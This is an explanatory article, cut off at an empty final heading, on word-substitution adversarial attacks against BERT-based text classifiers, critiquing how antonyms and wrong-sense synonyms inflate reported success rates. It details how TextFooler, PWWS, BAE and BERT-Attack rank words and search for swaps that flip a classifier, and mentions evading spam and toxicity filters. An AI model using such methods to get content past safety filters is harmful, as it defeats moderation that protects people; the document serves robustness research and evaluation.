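# Antonyms and wrong-sense synonyms in word-substitution attacks on text classifiers

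## How word-substitution attacks work and what they promise

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as film reviews into positive and negative or news items into topics. A word-substitution attack, often called a "synonym substitution attack", tests a classifier by swapping words in a text for supposed synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. The victim classifier, meaning the model under attack, classifies sentiment and is derived from BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. It labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. Changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" makes it label the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

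The changed answer is evidence that the classifier is fragile only because the two sentences mean the same thing. No reader would take the second one for a complaint, so the new answer must be a mistake, and a mistake over one synonym suggests that the classifier depends more on particular words than on the meaning of a review. With "Dreadful" in place of "Spotless", a negative answer would have been correct and would not have shown any weakness in the classifier.

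In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced TextFooler, the attack behind the "Spotless" example. They report that it cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% by replacing about 6% of the words.

TextFooler and its best-known relatives date from 2019 and 2020, but they remain standard test tools in 2026. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests a new method for detecting attacked texts, names TextFooler, PWWS and BAE as examples of state-of-the-art word-level attacks. Convenience is probably one reason they are still used, since TextAttack, Morris and colleagues' software toolkit, can run any of the three with a single command.

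### From a text to a wrong answer

TextFooler shows the usual procedure. The attacker cannot inspect the classifier, only send it texts and read off its answers and confidence scores.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. With X for the text, Y for the correct class and F_Y for the score of that class, the importance of a word w is

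I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w).

If deleting the word is enough to change the predicted class, the attack also adds the increase in the new class's score. It skips stop words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them would make the sentence ungrammatical.

The attack starts with the most important word and builds a candidate set, a list of possible replacements. TextFooler takes up to 50 words whose vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) are closest to the original word's vector. The attack removes candidates with a different part of speech from the original. It then puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and runs the old and new versions through a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole text into one vector. It uses the cosine similarity of the two vectors, a score for how closely they point the same way, as a proxy for similarity in meaning, and removes candidates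 that score below a threshold.

The attack then tests the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any change the classifier's prediction, the attack keeps the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word, so substitutions accumulate. In one large set of attacked news items, TextFooler changed about nine words out of 39 on average.

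This search favors the substitutions that most lower the classifier's score for the original label, so it depends heavily on the checks to remove words that change the meaning. Suppose "bad" is in the candidate set for "good". A competent classifier will correctly lower its positive score sharply, so the attack will prefer "bad" to a harmless synonym. If a candidate that changes the meaning passes the checks, it is more likely than a good one to end up in the finished text.

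### What makes an attacked text valid

Much the same team that built the toolkit, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, put the requirements into one definition. An altered text x_adv is a successful adversarial example for an original x, which the classifier F got right, if

G(F, x_adv) is true, and C₁(x, x_adv), …, Cₙ(x, x_adv) are all true.

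G is the goal function. In most attacks on classifiers, it is true whenever F gives any wrong class, but in a targeted attack F must give a specific wrong class. Each C is a constraint, a yes/no test that compares the altered text with the original.

The constraints fall into four kinds, which Morris and colleagues illustrate with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates the limit on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" violates the limit on grammar. Replacing "compare" with "conpp$haaare" violates the limit on overlap, which restricts how many characters may differ between the two texts. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but violates the limit on suspicion, because a reader may suspect that somebody has altered the text. Not every attacker needs to respect all four limits. Someone trying to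 get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but people who share an illegal PDF may not care that it looks altered. Morris and colleagues list synonym substitution among the attacks that are supposed to respect all four.

The limit on meaning can refer to either of two requirements, and the difference matters a great deal for what an attack proves. Meaning preservation requires the altered text to mean the same as the original, while label preservation requires only that it still belong to the original's correct class. Jin and colleagues list these as separate aims, asking that people assign the altered text to the same class and also judge that it means the same.

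Preserving a text's meaning is usually a stricter requirement than preserving its correct class. Morris and colleagues point out an exception: if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct class. It is easier to find substitutions that change the meaning but not the correct class. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, reprint an attacked news item about the poisoning of the Ukrainian politician Viktor Yushchenko. The attack replaces "blood" with "lineage" in a mention of a scientist "who analyzed his blood". The new claim is different and silly, but an editor would still file the story under world news. A classifier that moves it to another section has therefore made a real mistake, even though the attack changed the meaning.

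Swapping "good" for "bad" in a one-line review breaks both conditions. The attack does not detect this, because it counts any answer that differs from the original label as an error, and nobody relabels the altered text.

### WordNet synonyms

WordNet is a hand-compiled lexical database of English. It lists each word's senses, or distinct meanings, and groups words that share a sense into a synset. Chiang and Lee use "recommend" as their example. In the sense "express a good opinion of", its synset is {recommend, commend}. In the sense "push for something", it is {recommend, urge, advocate}. For the review sentence "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a matched-sense synonym, while "urge" is a mismatched-sense synonym because it is a synonym of "recommend" only in the other sense. WordNet also links a word in a given sense to its antonym, as with "good" and "bad".

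*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack called PWWS. For each word, PWWS collects all the WordNet synonyms, without checking which sense the word has in the text, and picks the one that most reduces the probability of the correct class. It ranks words for replacement by combining that reduction with the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when the word is replaced with an "unknown" marker.

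PWWS also replaces the name of a person or place with another name of the same type that is frequent in texts of the other classes and absent from texts of the correct class. Ren and colleagues describe the effect on meaning as slight, but this understates it, since changing the city named in a report changes which city the report is about.

### Neighbours among word vectors

A second source of substitutes is distance between word vectors, which can be small even for words with opposite meanings. Most word vectors come from a program that processes a very large body of text and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. This relies on the distributional hypothesis, which holds that such words have similar meanings. But "the food was good" and "the food was bad" are both ordinary sentences, and most sentences that can contain "good" can also contain "bad". The contexts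 show that both words evaluate something, but give much less evidence about whether the evaluation is positive or negative.

Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found the effect in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. The nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the list for "east" began with "west". The problem persists in recent text encoders, and Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, attribute it to the same hypothesis. In one strong encoder, "Global warming is real" had a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

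Counter-fitting, the remedy of Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. Let d(u, w) be the distance between two words, 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The method then minimises the sum of three penalties, with equal weights:

- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d(u, w)). This pushes the two vectors apart until they stand at right angles.
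- For each synonym pair, max(0, d(u, w)). This pulls the two together.
- For each pair of close neighbours in the original space, max(0, new distance − old distance). This keeps the adjustment from scattering words that the original vectors had placed together.

The lists used for counter-fitting contained 12,802 antonym pairs from WordNet and a paraphrase database, and 31,828 synonym pairs from the paraphrase database alone. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". Counter-fitting also raised the rank correlation between GloVe's scores and human ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 on a standard test of word similarity. TextFooler draws its 50 candidates from counter-fitted vectors.

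Counter-fitting addresses antonyms but not word senses, because each word still has a single vector for all its meanings. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their error analysis, where TextFooler changed "One man shows the ransom money to the other" to "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Testify" is close to "show" in the sense of giving evidence, but here "show" means "display".

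### Asking a language model

The remaining two sources use a masked language model, such as BERT, which has learned to predict missing words from the words on either side. Such models appeal to attackers because their suggestions fit the sentence. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, argue that an attack that uses only word vectors may replace "poor" with "broke" in "The restaurant service was poor", whereas one that uses the context can find "terrible".

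Garg and Ramakrishnan's attack, BAE, replaces the word with a mask and takes BERT's top 50 predictions for the gap. (BAE can also insert new words.) BERT then has only the context to predict from, so the problem with opposites returns in full. Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that for "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad". They rely on a part-of-speech filter and a sentence encoder to remove such candidates, but the part-of-speech filter can't remove this one, since both words are adjectives.

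*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives BERT the intact sentence and takes its top predictions at the position of the word to be replaced. Li and colleagues argue that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" is just as fluent, so they leave the word visible and expect suggestions closer to the original. In one of their attacked film reviews, "i highly recommend it" becomes "i inordinately recommend it", and the classifier's answer changes from positive to negative. Li and colleagues note that BERT still does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. They filter out antonyms with a dictionary, but only when the task is sentiment classification.

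Chiang and Lee swap these two attacks, saying that BERT-Attack masks the word and BAE leaves it visible. In the original papers, BERT-Attack masks words only while ranking their importance, which may have caused the mix-up, and BAE's pseudocode masks the word before generating candidates. The comments in TextAttack's version of BAE describe the same step. The error does not affect Chiang and Lee's count of how few candidates are real synonyms and only the attack names need correcting, because they ran both procedures on BERT directly.

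### Attack success rate

The attacks differ in their checks as much as in their candidates:

| Attack | Source of candidates | Main checks on meaning and grammar |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms from every sense; names of the same type | None |
| TextFooler | Nearest counter-fitted vectors | Part of speech, word similarity, sentence similarity |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions, word visible | Antonym dictionary (sentiment tasks only), sentence similarity |
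| BAE | BERT's predictions, word hidden | Part of speech, sentence similarity |

TextAttack's version of PWWS forbids changing the same word twice or touching stop words, and has no test of meaning at all.

These differences directly affect the attack success rate that papers report, which is the share of attempted texts on which the attack changes the classifier's answer while following its own rules. In the data that Chiang and Lee examine, PWWS succeeded on 4,140 news items against a BERT classifier, a rate of 57.25%, and TextFooler succeeded on 5,885, a rate of 81.39%. Both percentages imply about 7,230 attempts, although the test set holds 7,600 items. The rest are presumably items that the classifier already had wrong, which an attack skips. Some papers instead give after-attack accuracy, the share of all texts that the classifier still gets right after the attack. For the same data,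 this is about 41% for PWWS and 18% for TextFooler.

A high success rate can come from a clever search or from lax rules, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which. For this reason, TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly. Jin and colleagues tested the effect of one rule, TextFooler's sentence-similarity check. BERT's accuracy on a set of one-sentence film reviews fell to 11.5% with the check on, and to 6.2% with it off and everything else unchanged.

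## Why an antonym or a wrong-sense synonym changes the meaning

The argument that many of these swaps are invalid starts from how words carry meaning, so it does not depend on how often the swaps occur. It has four premises:

1. Words are synonyms or antonyms in particular senses. The relation does not hold between spellings.
2. In a given sentence, a word normally has one of its senses and none of the others.
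3. A synonym of some other sense therefore brings a different idea into the sentence, and an antonym of the sense in use brings in the opposite idea.
4. An attack has exposed a mistake only if the classifier's new answer is wrong for the altered text.

The first three premises imply that neither kind of swap preserves meaning. Together with the fourth, they imply that some reported successes are not classifier errors. The first premise is close to a definition, but the rest of the argument needs some qualification.

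### How pooled synsets produce wrong-sense synonyms

WordNet gives a word a separate synset, or set of synonyms, for each of its senses. Replacing a word with another from the same synset should keep a true sentence true, but only if the sentence uses the word in that sense. "Boot" and "trunk" are synonyms when they mean the luggage compartment of a car, but not when "boot" means footwear or "trunk" means an elephant's nose.

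In 1991 Miller and Teibel described synonymy and antonymy as pointers between word senses, and proposed using these pointers for word sense disambiguation, which means deciding automatically which sense a word has in its sentence. Their program would replace the ambiguous word with words related to each of its senses. This can separate the senses only if words from the wrong sense fit the sentence badly. Almost thirty years later, PWWS makes the same kind of substitution but treats every word it tries as a valid synonym.

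A synonym for one sense of "recommend" can be wrong for another. In the review sentence "I highly recommend it", "commend" fits and "urge" does not. Chiang and Lee illustrate another sense, "push for something", with a travel agent who recommends not travelling during the pandemic. There "urge" fits and "commend" does not, because the agent is giving advice, not praising anything.

An attack that looks up only the word cannot tell the two sentences apart. Write syn(w, s) for the synonyms of word w in sense s. PWWS uses the candidate set

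C(w) = syn(w, s₁) ∪ syn(w, s₂) ∪ … ∪ syn(w, sₙ),

which pools all n senses of the word. Only the synonyms of the sense in the sentence are safe. For "recommend", these two senses put "commend", "urge" and "advocate" in the pool, and only "commend" fits the review. Words with more senses tend to have a smaller share of safe candidates.

The results can be hard to read. In one news item that Chiang and Lee reprint, PWWS changed the headline "Ky. Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" to "Ky. Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". "Yield" is a synonym of "grant" in the sense of conceding, and "bailiwick" is a synonym of "study" in the sense of a field of knowledge. Later in the same item, "A company" became "amp company", because "A" is also the symbol for the ampere. In the item about Yushchenko's poisoning, "around the world" became "around the cosmos", although "world" there means this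 planet and "cosmos" means everything that exists. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) shows PWWS replacing "toaster" with "wassailer", a word for someone who drinks toasts.

Attacks that use word vectors also choose synonyms for the wrong sense, as when TextFooler replaced "show" with "testify". In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) attacked programs that find names in text. Their 50 candidates to replace "surfed" in "surfed the Internet" included "googled" but also "paddled". In "to vie for top UN post", the attack replaced "vie" with "existence", because "vie" is French for "life". TextFooler's change of "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction" probably has a similar cause, since "great" can mean "very large". Morris and colleagues list this change as one that would make a reader suspicious,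 but it also changes the sense.

A wrong-sense synonym sometimes leaves the meaning mostly intact, because dictionary senses overlap. Someone who has a good opinion of a film usually wants others to see it, so most people would still read "I highly urge it" as praise, though the English is clumsy. "Around the cosmos" is also understandable. But replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind", an example from *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022), gives the phrase an unrelated meaning. How much the meaning changes depends on how far apart the two senses are, which a yes/no sorting by synset does not measure.

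Wrong-sense synonyms also tend to change a text's meaning more than its correct label. A favourable review with "urge" in it is still favourable, so a classifier that labels it negative has made a mistake, even though the attack did not keep the exact meaning. But as the swaps accumulate, the correct label becomes unclear. It is hard to say which section of a newspaper should carry a story about profits that "yield to bailiwick Peptides", and without a clear correct label, we cannot say that the classifier got the text wrong.

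### Antonyms and false successes

Replacing a word with an antonym of the sense in use can also change which answer is correct. Let f(x) be the classifier's answer for a text x, and O(x) the correct answer. Chen, Ji and Evans define the attacker's goal as finding an altered text x_adv for which f(x_adv) ≠ O(x_adv). In practice, a word-substitution attack checks whether f(x_adv) ≠ O(x), using the correct answer for the original text. The two tests are sure to agree only if the swap has not changed the correct answer.

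For a task with two classes and a classifier that got the original right, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Classifier keeps its answer | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Swap leaves the correct class unchanged | Classifier is right; attack records a failure | Classifier is wrong; attack records a success |
| Swap changes the correct class | Classifier is wrong; attack records a failure | Classifier is right; attack records a false success |

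In the bottom row, the attack's score is reversed. With more than two classes, the classifier may also switch to a class that fits neither text, which is a real error. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) makes the same point about sentiment analysis, noting that an attack defeats its own purpose if the altered text changes the answer the classifier should give. It adds that few of the attacks it covers account for this.

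Morris and colleagues give a real example. BERT classified a review as positive when it credited a film's makers with "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT switched to negative. This counts as a successful attack. But "baffling" and "sappy" are both complaints, so a reader would probably call the new review negative too, in which case BERT classified both versions correctly.

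The three swaps in that review change its meaning in different ways. "Baffling" replaces praise with a complaint. "Sappy" keeps the idea of romance but adds contempt. "Motorbike" relates to riding a vehicle, but the reviewer meant an experience.

A filter that looks up antonyms in WordNet would probably let "baffling" replace "riveting". *WNGLOSS* (2006), WordNet's glossary, distinguishes direct antonyms from indirect ones, which an adjective has only through a similar word. Its example of an indirect pair is "wet" and "parched", which are opposites because "parched" is similar to "dry". "Baffling" is hardly even an indirect opposite of "riveting". The natural opposite is "boring", and a thriller can be both riveting and baffling. The two words conflict only in what they suggest about the film's quality, but that is what a sentiment label records. Since WordNet most likely wouldn't identify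 "baffling" as an antonym here, the number of listed antonyms is a poor guide to the number of false successes.

In topic classification, replacing a word with its antonym can reverse a statement's meaning without changing its correct class. If the Kentucky headline had become "Ky. Company Loses Grant to Study Peptides", it would report the opposite of what happened but still belong in the same section. A classifier that assigned it to a different section would be wrong, as with the substitution of "lineage" for "blood".

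Chen, Ji and Evans describe a similar case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They change "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". The swap reverses what the speaker says about the weather, but it doesn't affect whether "we should have some outdoor activities" follows, because that depends on the second half of the sentence. So replacing a word with an antonym of the sense in use changes the text's meaning, but the attack's success is false only if the correct label depends on that word. Human labellers are needed to determine how often this happens in attacked texts.

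### Opposites of a sense the sentence does not use

Chiang and Lee separate synonyms by sense but put all antonyms in one group, because they think no antonym is a valid replacement, whichever sense it opposes. They are nearly always right, but the reason an antonym is invalid varies. Antonymy depends on sense, as synonymy does. The Global WordNet documentation defines antonymy as a link between two senses or two synsets.

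The antonym of "right" is "wrong" in one sense and "left" in another. In "She gave the right answer", replacing "right" with "wrong" reverses the meaning. Replacing it with "left" doesn't deny that the answer was correct, but it makes the sentence confusing because "left", like a wrong-sense synonym, introduces an unrelated idea.

This affects the label too. If a text is about whether somebody did well, "wrong" may change its correct class, but "left" gives a reader no reason to change it, so a classifier that switches its answer because of "left" has probably made a mistake. There are exceptions, because some words sound like a judgement in almost any sentence. Global WordNet gives "smart" and "stupid" as an example of an antonym pair. In "a smart jacket", "smart" means elegant, so "stupid" is the opposite of a sense that the phrase does not use. But "a stupid jacket" is an insult, so a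 negative label would be correct.

A single group is enough for counting valid replacements, which is Chiang and Lee's purpose, and antonyms are rare among the candidates they examined. Estimating false successes would require splitting the group. In principle, rejecting every antonym could also exclude a good replacement, because a few words have opposite senses, such as "cleave", which can mean "split" or "stick". Chiang and Lee avoid this by checking each word against the lists of synonyms before checking for antonyms.

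### When a synonym has the right sense and still fails

A synonym with the right sense can still be a poor replacement because, as Chiang and Lee acknowledge, it may not go with the words around it. In their example, "I highly commend it" has roughly the right meaning, but few people would write it because the usual phrase is "highly recommend".

Synonyms can also differ in formality or attitude, because members of a synset need only leave the truth of a sentence unchanged. Dirkson and colleagues found that BERT was vulnerable when rare synonyms replaced common words, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". "A salubrious meal" means the same as "a healthy meal" but sounds odd. A difference in attitude can change the meaning more. A reviewer who calls a film "sappy" may be describing the same love story as one who calls it "romantic", but is not recommending it.

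Chiang and Lee reply that being a WordNet synonym is a minimum requirement, so failures within the right synset only add to the number of bad swaps. This is a good reply if the requirement really is a minimum, but the requirement is probably a little too strict to be one. In "The restaurant service was poor", Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest replacing "poor" with "terrible", which makes the complaint stronger but keeps it the same complaint. A reader might accept the swap whether or not WordNet lists the two words together. WordNet is therefore better at showing whether two words share a sense than whether one can replace the other, and relying on it can both allow bad swaps and rule out good ones.

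### What the attacker needs to keep

Some attackers do not need to preserve the full meaning. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, classify attacks partly by what the attacker has to preserve. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must preserve the content, because viewers want to watch that match. But the streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes. A spammer has no original to preserve and can use any text that gets past the filter and delivers the advertisement.

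Chen, Gao and colleagues apply this reasoning to text. People who post hate speech want to get past a filter and still deliver the insult, but they do not need to hide that the post was altered. The researchers therefore rank fooling the detector, keeping the "adversarial meaning" and making few queries above small changes and good grammar. The adversarial meaning is the abuse in an attack on a toxicity filter, and the unwanted message in an attack on a spam filter.

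A change of meaning can also be harmless for some tasks. Dirkson and colleagues consider replacing "Japan" with "China" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The new sentence is false, but it is still a fair test because their programs only have to recognise that the last word names a place.

This objection is sound, so we can't call a swap invalid without knowing the purpose of the attack. But it justifies fewer swaps than it might seem to. A spammer can let the surrounding text become nonsense, but can't let a wrong-sense synonym replace the word for the product on sale. The "wassailer" example comes from an offensive post, and Chen, Gao and colleagues use it to show how PWWS garbles the message. They suggest that a real attacker might instead put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end.

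The objection does not justify antonyms in sentiment tasks either. Gilmer and colleagues assume that an attacker succeeds by causing a labelling error. They warn that the exercise may reveal little about the system's security if the attacker can reach the same goal more easily without causing such an error. Someone who wants a negative label and does not mind what the review says can write a negative review, which is much the same as changing "good" to "bad".

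Most papers on word substitution are not about such attackers. Chen, Gao and colleagues distinguish four uses of adversarial texts: exposing security problems, evaluating robustness, explaining a model's decisions and providing extra training data. The earlier attacks they survey mostly target sentiment analysis, natural language inference and news classification, where usually nobody is trying to get a message past a filter, so the results are mainly useful for evaluating robustness. For that purpose, the altered text must at least keep its correct class, and it must also keep its meaning if the paper claims that synonyms fooled the classifier.

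### Tests in which the answer should change

Antonym swaps are legitimate and useful when the tester expects a new answer. Chen, Ji and Evans call an error "fickle" if the classifier changes its answer when it should not, and "obstinate" if the classifier keeps its answer when it should change it. An obstinate error means that f(x_adv) = f(x) although O(x_adv) ≠ O(x), which is the lower left cell of the table above. In one example, BERT correctly classified two questions about the difference between analog and digital as duplicates. After "sameness" replaced "difference" in one of them, BERT still classified them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

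Chen, Ji and Evans chose tasks with pairs of sentences because replacing a word in one sentence with its antonym is likely to change how that sentence relates to the other. They replaced only one word in each example, and they used only question pairs that were already duplicates, since an antonym is unlikely to turn two different questions into the same question. In natural language inference, they left out pairs in which the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, because an antonym might not change that label.

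*Generating Content-Preserving and Semantics-Flipping Adversarial Text* (2022) reports obstinate errors in both sentiment analysis and inference, where classifiers gave the same answer to texts with similar content but the opposite meaning. The examples also caused such errors in language services from Microsoft and Google.

TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language models, has an antonym swap for sentence matching, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Its documentation gives the pair "I hate this book." and "This book is my favorite." with the label 0, presumably for "no match". The swap looks up an antonym for the word's sense in the sentence, which it identifies with the Lesk algorithm, a 1986 method that picks the sense whose dictionary entry shares the most words with the sentence. Without this step, the toolkit could replace "right" with "left" in "the right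 answer", which would not change the label in a predictable way. But the algorithm can pick the wrong sense. In the documentation's example, "I went to the bank to deposit money", it returns the sense of "bank" as a container for keeping money at home, such as a piggy bank.

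## Sorting replacement words with WordNet

Chiang and Lee counted how often attacks use wrong-sense synonyms and antonyms, which change what a sentence means. They used a public collection of attacked texts that KiYoon Yoo and colleagues had generated with TextAttack. Most of the counts are for attacks on a BERT classifier that sorts short news items from the AG-News dataset into four topics. For each replaced word, a program compared the replacement with WordNet's entries for the original word and put the swap into one of five groups.

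### The sorting procedure

Take an original word w and its replacement r. After changing both to lower case, the program builds four sets:

- F, the other forms of w, which come from two software libraries, LemmInflect and NLTK. They include inflections, such as "recommends" for "recommend", and derived words, such as "recommendation".
- S, the matched-sense synonyms. An automatic word sense disambiguation program from NLTK decides which sense w has in the original text, and WordNet supplies the synonyms for that sense.
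- D, the mismatched-sense synonyms, which are WordNet's synonyms for all the other senses of w.
- A, the antonyms that WordNet gives for w in any sense.

It then removes overlaps between the first three sets, in this order:

F ← F \ {w}

S ← S \ F \ {w}

D ← D \ S \ F \ {w}

The backslash means "without the members of". Finally, the program looks for r in F, then S, then D, then A, and stops at the first set that contains it. If none of them contains r, the swap goes into the group "other".

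The order decides how a word that belongs to several sets is counted, and it mostly favours the attack. A word that is a synonym of w in both the right sense and a wrong one counts as matched, and a word that is both a synonym and an antonym counts as a synonym. The exception is a form of w that is also a matched-sense synonym, which counts only as a form and not as a synonym. Chiang and Lee keep word forms separate because forms are hard to classify as matched or mismatched. They think such swaps keep the meaning but are mostly ungrammatical.

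For example, PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos" in the news item about Viktor Yushchenko's poisoning. F contains "worlds" but not "cosmos". Chiang and Lee give the sense of "world" here as "the 3rd planet from the sun; the planet we live on". WordNet's synonyms for that sense are "earth" and "globe", so "cosmos" is not in S either. But "cosmos" is a synonym for another sense of "world", "everything that exists anywhere". The program therefore finds "cosmos" in D and counts the swap as mismatched without checking the antonyms. If PWWS had chosen "globe", the swap would have counted as matched.

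### The swaps that attacks made

PWWS made 26,600 swaps in the 4,140 news items on which it fooled the BERT classifier. Chiang and Lee report two different breakdowns of these swaps, one in their main text and one in an appendix. The appendix also covers TextFooler, which uses counter-fitted word vectors, and BAE, which uses BERT's predictions:

| Type of swap | PWWS, main text | PWWS, appendix | TextFooler | BAE |
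|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonym | 5,398 (20.2%) | 4,319 (16.2%) | 399 (0.8%) | 21 (0.9%) |
| Mismatched-sense synonym | 20,055 (75.4%) | 19,467 (73.2%) | 1,632 (3.3%) | 39 (1.6%) |
| Form of the same word | about 3.8% | 1,026 (3.9%) | 2,471 (5.0%) | 184 (7.7%) |
| Antonym | not given | 0 | 0 | 8 (0.3%) |
| Other | not given | 1,788 (6.7%) | 45,008 (90.9%) | 2,128 (89.4%) |

According to the figures in the main text, a text that PWWS attacked successfully contains 6.4 swaps on average. About 1.3 of them are synonyms in the right sense, and 4.8 are synonyms in a wrong sense.

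The two breakdowns for PWWS agree on the number of word forms, so the discrepancy must come from how the program looked up synonyms. The appendix has 1,079 fewer matched and 588 fewer mismatched synonyms than the main text. It also has 1,788 swaps in an "other" group that is missing from the main text. This is odd because PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, so the program should find nearly all of them there.

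Chiang and Lee do not explain the difference. One possible cause is part of speech. In "Grant to Study Peptides", "study" is a verb, but PWWS replaced it with "bailiwick", a synonym of the noun. A program that looks up every sense of "study" will find "bailiwick" among the synonyms, while one that looks up only the verb senses will label it "other". The share of right-sense synonyms is either about a fifth or about a sixth, and both are low for an attack that is supposed to use synonyms.

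About nine in ten of the swaps made by TextFooler and BAE are in the "other" group, where WordNet lists the replacement as neither a synonym nor an antonym of the original word. Wrong-sense synonyms make up only 3.3% of TextFooler's swaps and 1.6% of BAE's. They still outnumber right-sense synonyms, by about four to one for TextFooler and two to one for BAE, but both attacks use so few synonyms of any kind that this hardly affects the finished texts. The objection about word senses therefore applies mainly to PWWS, and an argument that TextFooler and BAE change the meaning has to be based on the "other" words.

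The classifier under attack makes little difference to these proportions. Chiang and Lee repeated the count for attacks on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and on two older kinds of neural network. Across these three classifiers, the matched share for PWWS ranged from 15.7% to 16.8%. The "other" share ranged from 91.4% to 92.5% for TextFooler and from 87.8% to 88.9% for BAE.

The kind of text also made little difference, at least for TextFooler. Its "other" share was 90.1% on SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, and 88.3% on the much longer IMDB reviews.

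### Candidate sets before any checks

The finished texts contain only the words that survived an attack's checks and its search. To find out what the attacks have to choose from, Chiang and Lee also sorted raw candidate sets. They took the words that TextFooler had replaced in the AG-News items and drew up 30 candidates for each word from three sources. Using the same words for every source makes the results comparable. These are the average numbers per set:

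| Source of the 30 candidates | Matched-sense synonyms | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 0 |
| BERT's predictions, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| BERT's predictions, word visible | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Even the best source supplies only about one right-sense synonym for every four or five sets. With the word hidden, BERT supplies one for every twelve or thirteen sets, and almost as many antonyms. This fits Garg and Ramakrishnan's warning that BERT may propose "bad" for "good". Leaving the word visible gives more synonyms, as the BERT-Attack paper predicted, but also more antonyms.

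Chiang and Lee list candidate replacements for some words in a headline about a "Second Private Team" that is about to launch a rocket. For "private", the counter-fitted vectors produce "clandestine", "undercover" and "soldier", which relate to secrecy and to the army rank. When the word is hidden, BERT produces "google", "ukrainian" and "baltimore", which could describe a team but have nothing to do with being private. When the word is visible, it produces "personal" and "independent", but also "public". Some of the vector candidates are not English, such as "grupo" for "team" and "jeux" (French for "games") for "sets".

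Right-sense synonyms make up 0.7% of the average vector-based set and 0.8% of TextFooler's actual swaps. The comparison is rough because TextFooler draws 50 candidates rather than 30, but it doesn't suggest that the checks and the search raise the share of real synonyms by much. A shorter candidate list might contain fewer bad words, but Chiang and Lee note that attackers seldom use one because it often lowers the attack success rate.

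### Opposites that WordNet does not list

Antonym swaps, such as the standard example of "good" and "bad", are rare in all these counts. They account for 8 of BAE's 2,380 swaps against BERT, and for 26 of about 11,500 when the other three classifiers are included. TextFooler used none against BERT on AG-News and 21 among roughly 132,000 swaps in IMDB reviews.

For two of the attacks, the method almost guarantees a low number of antonyms. PWWS chooses replacements from WordNet's synonyms, and the sorting procedure checks for synonyms before antonyms, so it could hardly label any of them antonyms. TextFooler uses word vectors in which counter-fitting has already pushed apart many of WordNet's antonym pairs, and Chiang and Lee then used WordNet again to look for antonyms. A count of zero shows that counter-fitting worked for the pairs WordNet lists, but it is weak evidence about opposites that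 WordNet doesn't list.

WordNet lacks many antonyms because it links only direct ones, such as "good" and "bad". Chiang and Lee describe looking up a word's antonyms, but they don't mention following similarity links to find more. Under that procedure, if an attack replaced "good" with "terrible" in a review, the replacement would be counted as "other" rather than as an antonym.

The rocket story probably contains an antonym that the program missed. TextFooler changed "its manned rocket" to "its desolate bomb". "Manned" means that there are people on board, and a desolate place is one without people. But WordNet's antonym of "manned" is "unmanned", so the program does not classify "desolate" as an opposite, and the antonym count for this set of attacks is still zero.

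Many swaps also contradict the original without using an opposite. In the same story, a prize of 10 million dollars becomes one of 10 billion. In another, arthritis patients in Singapore become bursitis patients in Malaysia. Dictionaries don't list "Malaysia" as an antonym of "Singapore", but swapping them makes the report as false as inserting "not" would. The antonym count is therefore a lower bound on the number of opposites, and an even poorer guide to how many swaps make a true statement false.

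### How NLTK chooses a sense

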